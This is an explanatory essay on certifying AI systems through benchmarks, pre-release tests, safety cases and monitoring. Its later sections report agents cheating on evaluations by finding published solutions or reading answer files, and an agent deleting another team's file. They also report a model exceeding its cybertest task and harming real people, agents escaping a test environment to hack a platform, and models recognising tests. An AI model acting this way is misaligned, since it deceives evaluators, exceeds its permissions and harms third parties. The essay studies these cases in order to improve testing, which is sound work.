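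Some of the scores also reflect the tests more than the models. Every model scored 1 for protecting personal data, because the available benchmarks couldn't detect memorised data in any of them, and 0 for marking its text as machine-made, because none had a built-in watermark. Guldimann and colleagues found no adequate way to measure explainability or corrigibility (how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome). They also found no technical requirements for the model in the category of human oversight, which depends on the product and organisation around the model.

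The 2024 paper offers COMPL-AI as a tool for self-assessment and states that it has no legal force. COMPL-AI sets no pass marks. The paper also says that a public leaderboard isn't the aim, but the project page now advertises one, which gives companies a reason to aim for the score.

### AILuminate

MLCommons, an industry consortium that also benchmarks computer chips, released AILuminate in December 2024. The benchmark measures how often a chatbot gives an unsafe answer in 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, suicide and privacy. The English version has 12,000 practice prompts and another 12,000 that MLCommons keeps hidden. A group of AI models judges the answers. A chatbot's grade depends mostly on how it compares with a reference system based on small, freely available models that gave relatively few unsafe answers.

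| Grade | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Fewer than 0.1% |
| Very good | Less than half the reference system's rate |
| Good | Between half and one and a half times the reference rate |
| Fair | Between one and a half and three times the reference rate |
| Poor | More than three times the reference rate |

In the first results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was "very good" and GPT-4o was "good". No system was "excellent".

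The hidden prompts and published grade boundaries make this benchmark much closer to a certification test than COMPL-AI. But only the top grade has an absolute limit, and none of the grades is based on an analysis of how much harm is tolerable. A "good" system is about as safe as the reference system, which may or may not be safe enough for a school.

The top grade is also hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that its true rate of unsafe answers is below 0.1%, a system could give at most six unsafe answers to 12,000 randomly drawn prompts. If the AI judges wrongly marked 1% of safe answers as unsafe, a perfectly safe system would appear to give about 120 unsafe answers.

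MLCommons wrote the prompts to cover the hazards it tests for, so they aren't a sample of what people ask. Each test consists of a single prompt. In October 2025, MLCommons published a draft test that adds common jailbreak techniques, which lowered the safety score by about 20 percentage points on average across 39 text models. This supports Nessler and colleagues' distinction between ordinary prompts and a determined search.

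Other groups use the word "certificate" more loosely. EuroSafeAI's *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity* is a table of benchmark grades for 17 models, labelled preliminary. The five highest-ranked models all scored 100 on one criterion, so that criterion doesn't help a buyer choose between them.

### China's pre-release assessment

China has gone furthest in making a benchmark a condition for release. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. A technical document, TC260-003, set out the test in 2024, and a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced that document in November 2025. The table gives figures from the 2024 document.

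| Part of the test | Questions | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Questions covering 31 listed risks | At least 1,000, drawn from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | At least 300, drawn from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the service should answer | At least 300, drawn from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

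The test has a minimum size and fixed pass marks, which the EU AI Act lacks. It also limits unnecessary refusals, because a service could otherwise pass by refusing everything.

The main pass mark is lenient. A service that gives 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions passes, although its true failure rate on the question bank could be as high as 11.7% (the 95% upper confidence bound). A single pass mark for all 31 risks can also hide a complete failure on one of them. The company can build the question bank and run the assessment itself, so even a perfect result applies only to questions the company chose. The authorities can run their own tests before accepting the registration.

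The test also enforces political limits. Its first group of risks concerns "core socialist values" and includes content that could undermine state power. A service can therefore fail for giving a truthful answer about Chinese history. Nessler and colleagues had warned that legal limits on what AI assistants may express would restrict how people form opinions, and a pass mark makes such limits easier to enforce.

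### The EU Code of Practice

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and are separate from its rules for high-risk systems. *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (Ivanov and Penchev, 2024) summarises them. All providers must document their models, though those that release a model openly are exempt from some duties. If a model poses a "systemic risk", the provider must also evaluate it, test it against attacks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and tampering. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

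The Act requires these evaluations to follow "standardised protocols", but few exist. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains what providers can do in the meantime. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories examine at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, powerful cyberattacks, loss of human control over the model, and large-scale manipulation. They first decide what level of risk they will accept, then evaluate the model, usually with help from outside evaluators. They send the EU's AI Office a report before release.

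This process doesn't end in a certificate. The provider sets its own acceptance criteria, no notified body examines the model, and the model gets no CE mark. A provider can use the Code to show that it meets its duties, but following the Code doesn't create the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would. The AI Office can ask for more information or evaluate a model itself, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the 2026 amendment expanded the Office's enforcement role.

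Unlike the forklift camera, a model passes a test for risks like these if it is bad at the dangerous task or reliably refuses to do it. Evaluators have to try hard to make the model succeed, because a poor result may only mean that they used the wrong prompts or tools.

### Testing by governments

AISI has worked on more than 30 advanced systems in two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It tests systems before and after release and passes its findings to the companies so they can improve their safeguards (*AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*). Its US counterpart, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. AISI and the US center have tested some models together.

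Companies take part voluntarily. The institutes set no pass mark and issue no certificate, so a company can release a model whatever the institutes find. In return, the institutes can get access that a certifier would struggle to obtain, including to unreleased versions with the safeguards switched off. This arrangement is good for finding problems, but a buyer can't infer from "tested by AISI" that the model passed.

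Testing can itself be dangerous. In a 2026 cybersecurity test, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access and added live monitoring. It resumed most testing around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

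### Saturated tests

A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right. It can then no longer rank those models, but if it tests a necessary skill, a certifier can still use it to reject products that lack that skill.

Saturation is a much bigger problem for tests of dangerous abilities. If a model solves 5% of a set of hacking tasks, the provider can argue that it would be of little use to criminals. If a later model solves all of them, the provider can no longer make that argument, and the test can't show how much further the model's abilities extend. The evaluator then needs harder tasks, and models may soon solve those too.

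### Agents that cheat

Some high scores come from cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Some had searched the internet for published solutions, and others had read the answer from the test system's files. Telling the models to solve the tasks legitimately didn't stop this. Eight models passed some tasks by cheating even under the strictest prompt, which listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant failure.

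Gray Swan directly measures how often AI agents cheat. Its test covers 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

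A gap that large is probably real, and a buyer could reasonably use it to avoid the worst models. But the 0.8% isn't a forecast of how often GPT-6.2 Astra will cheat in an office. Gray Swan wrote the scenarios rather than sampling them from customers' work, and repeating a scenario adds much less information than testing a new one. Even if the 25 scenarios were a random sample and a model cheated in none of them, it could still be prone to cheating in up to 11% of scenarios.

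Cheating can also affect systems outside the test. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Certifiers therefore have to read the records of what an agent did as well as count the tests it passed.

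### Models that suspect a test

Unlike a forklift camera, which can't tell a staged approach from a real one, many language models can now recognize a test, or at least consider that they might be in one. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), as reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

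Statistical testing relies on the product behaving in the test as it would in use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of runs when it suspects a test and in 5% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, the tester measures:

0.96 × 0.1% + 0.04 × 5% = 0.3%

If it has the same suspicion in only 10% of real use, the rate there is:

0.10 × 0.1% + 0.90 × 5% = 4.5%

The real rate is 15 times the measured rate of 0.3%. A larger test would only make the measured rate more precise. The tester could look at just the runs in which the model showed no suspicion, but a test of 1,000 runs would include only about 40 of them. Even if all 40 were clean, the upper confidence bound on the rate would be 7%.

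These figures are invented, and a model can suspect it is being tested without behaving any differently. Anthropic has looked for cases where the suspicion does affect behaviour. In 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, internal signals linked awareness of a test to a substantive choice by the model, up from 36% for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that the company hardly estimates how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, nobody can correct the test result for the effect.

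Testers disagree about how to interpret good results. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when testers examined the cybersecurity incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic differ on whether the newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of the test.

Bad results are easier to interpret. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it stated, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought it was in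 a simulation. A model that can convince itself that real people are simulated may also do so after release.

The car industry has had a similar problem. In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had installed software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The EU responded by adding tests on ordinary roads. Language models can learn to recognise tests without being deliberately programmed to, but the remedy is the same. Testers should make tests as close to real use as possible, for instance by replaying real customers' tasks with their permission.

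### Certifying applications

Certifying the products built on a model avoids many of these problems. The EU's high-risk rules already do this, since they apply to systems with particular uses. A hiring tool for nursing jobs has an operating domain even if it uses a language model. A tester can draw real applications at random and count how many qualified applicants the tool overlooks. With the 5% limit from the earlier example, the tool could pass after as few as 59 qualified applicants if it overlooked none. The model is also less likely to behave differently in the test, because real applications sent through the usual software look the same as any others.

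The way a product uses a model can matter more than the model's benchmark scores. MolTrust (2026) describes an Aithos Foundation test of 13 models working as agents in ten simulated scenarios. The best complied with selected EU rules on AI and data protection in 63% of cases and the worst in 7%. These rates don't apply to any real product, because a company can add checks that block illegal actions. But they are a good reason not to assume that an application is lawful just because its model answers questions well.

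An application's certificate is valid only for the model inside it. If the supplier replaces the model, the hiring tool's maker has to test again, so it should insist on a fixed version and advance notice of changes. Further training can also change a model's benchmark results. INSAIT, a research institute that helped create COMPL-AI, found that DeepSeek models produced less toxic text than the Llama and Qwen models they were based on.

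Even a narrow application has users who try to make it produce a particular output. An applicant could hide an instruction in a CV that tells the model to recommend them, and a random sample of past CVs may not contain any such instructions. The certifier would need a separate test in which skilled people attack the tool.

Application tests also can't cover everything. A general chatbot is itself an application, but it has no definite purpose to test it against. And if a model can help someone make a biological weapon, certifying hiring tools built on it won't reduce that risk. Model providers should therefore test for dangerous abilities, and application providers should test how well their products work, since each has information the other lacks.

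### Safety cases for models

For the most dangerous abilities, a provider can write a safety case like those for driverless vehicles. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes this kind of argument about the risk that its models act harmfully on their own. It has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that safeguards would probably limit the harm if a model misbehaved. The evidence includes experience with earlier models, experiments on models deliberately trained to misbehave, and an assessment of the current models.

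Combining different kinds of evidence is better than relying on a single benchmark score, because a weakness in one test doesn't necessarily defeat the whole argument. But the different kinds of evidence can fail together, like the camera and radar that miss the same people. A model's ability to recognise tests could undermine both the assessment of its behaviour and the claim that it has no hidden abilities. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

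The conclusions are also hard to check against a pass mark. Anthropic calls various outcomes "unlikely", "very unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and another expert could choose a different phrase for the same evidence. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the conclusions, as the makers of driverless cars do in theirs. A safety case for a model would deserve more trust if an independent body could access the evidence, run its own experiments and delay the release.

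### Monitoring after release

Monitoring measures behaviour in real use, so it doesn't depend on a list of purposes drawn up in advance. It can also reveal failures that no tester thought of. Companies often use one AI model to check another's actions and written reasoning. AISI uses the term "monitorability" for how well monitors can catch a system's misbehaviour, and reports that several properties that monitorability depends on are weakening. A certifier that relied on monitoring would therefore have to test the monitor too, and repeat the test for each new model.

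Monitoring also comes too late to prevent a harm that is severe the first time it happens. And if a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), other people can run the model on their own computers, where the company cannot monitor or recall it.

If a model runs only on its provider's servers, a gradual release limits the damage it can do. Suppose a chatbot handles a million conversations a day and its provider gives a new version 1% of them, chosen at random. If no serious harm occurs in 30 days, the provider can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate of serious harm is below about 1 in 100,000 conversations, as long as it would have noticed every case.
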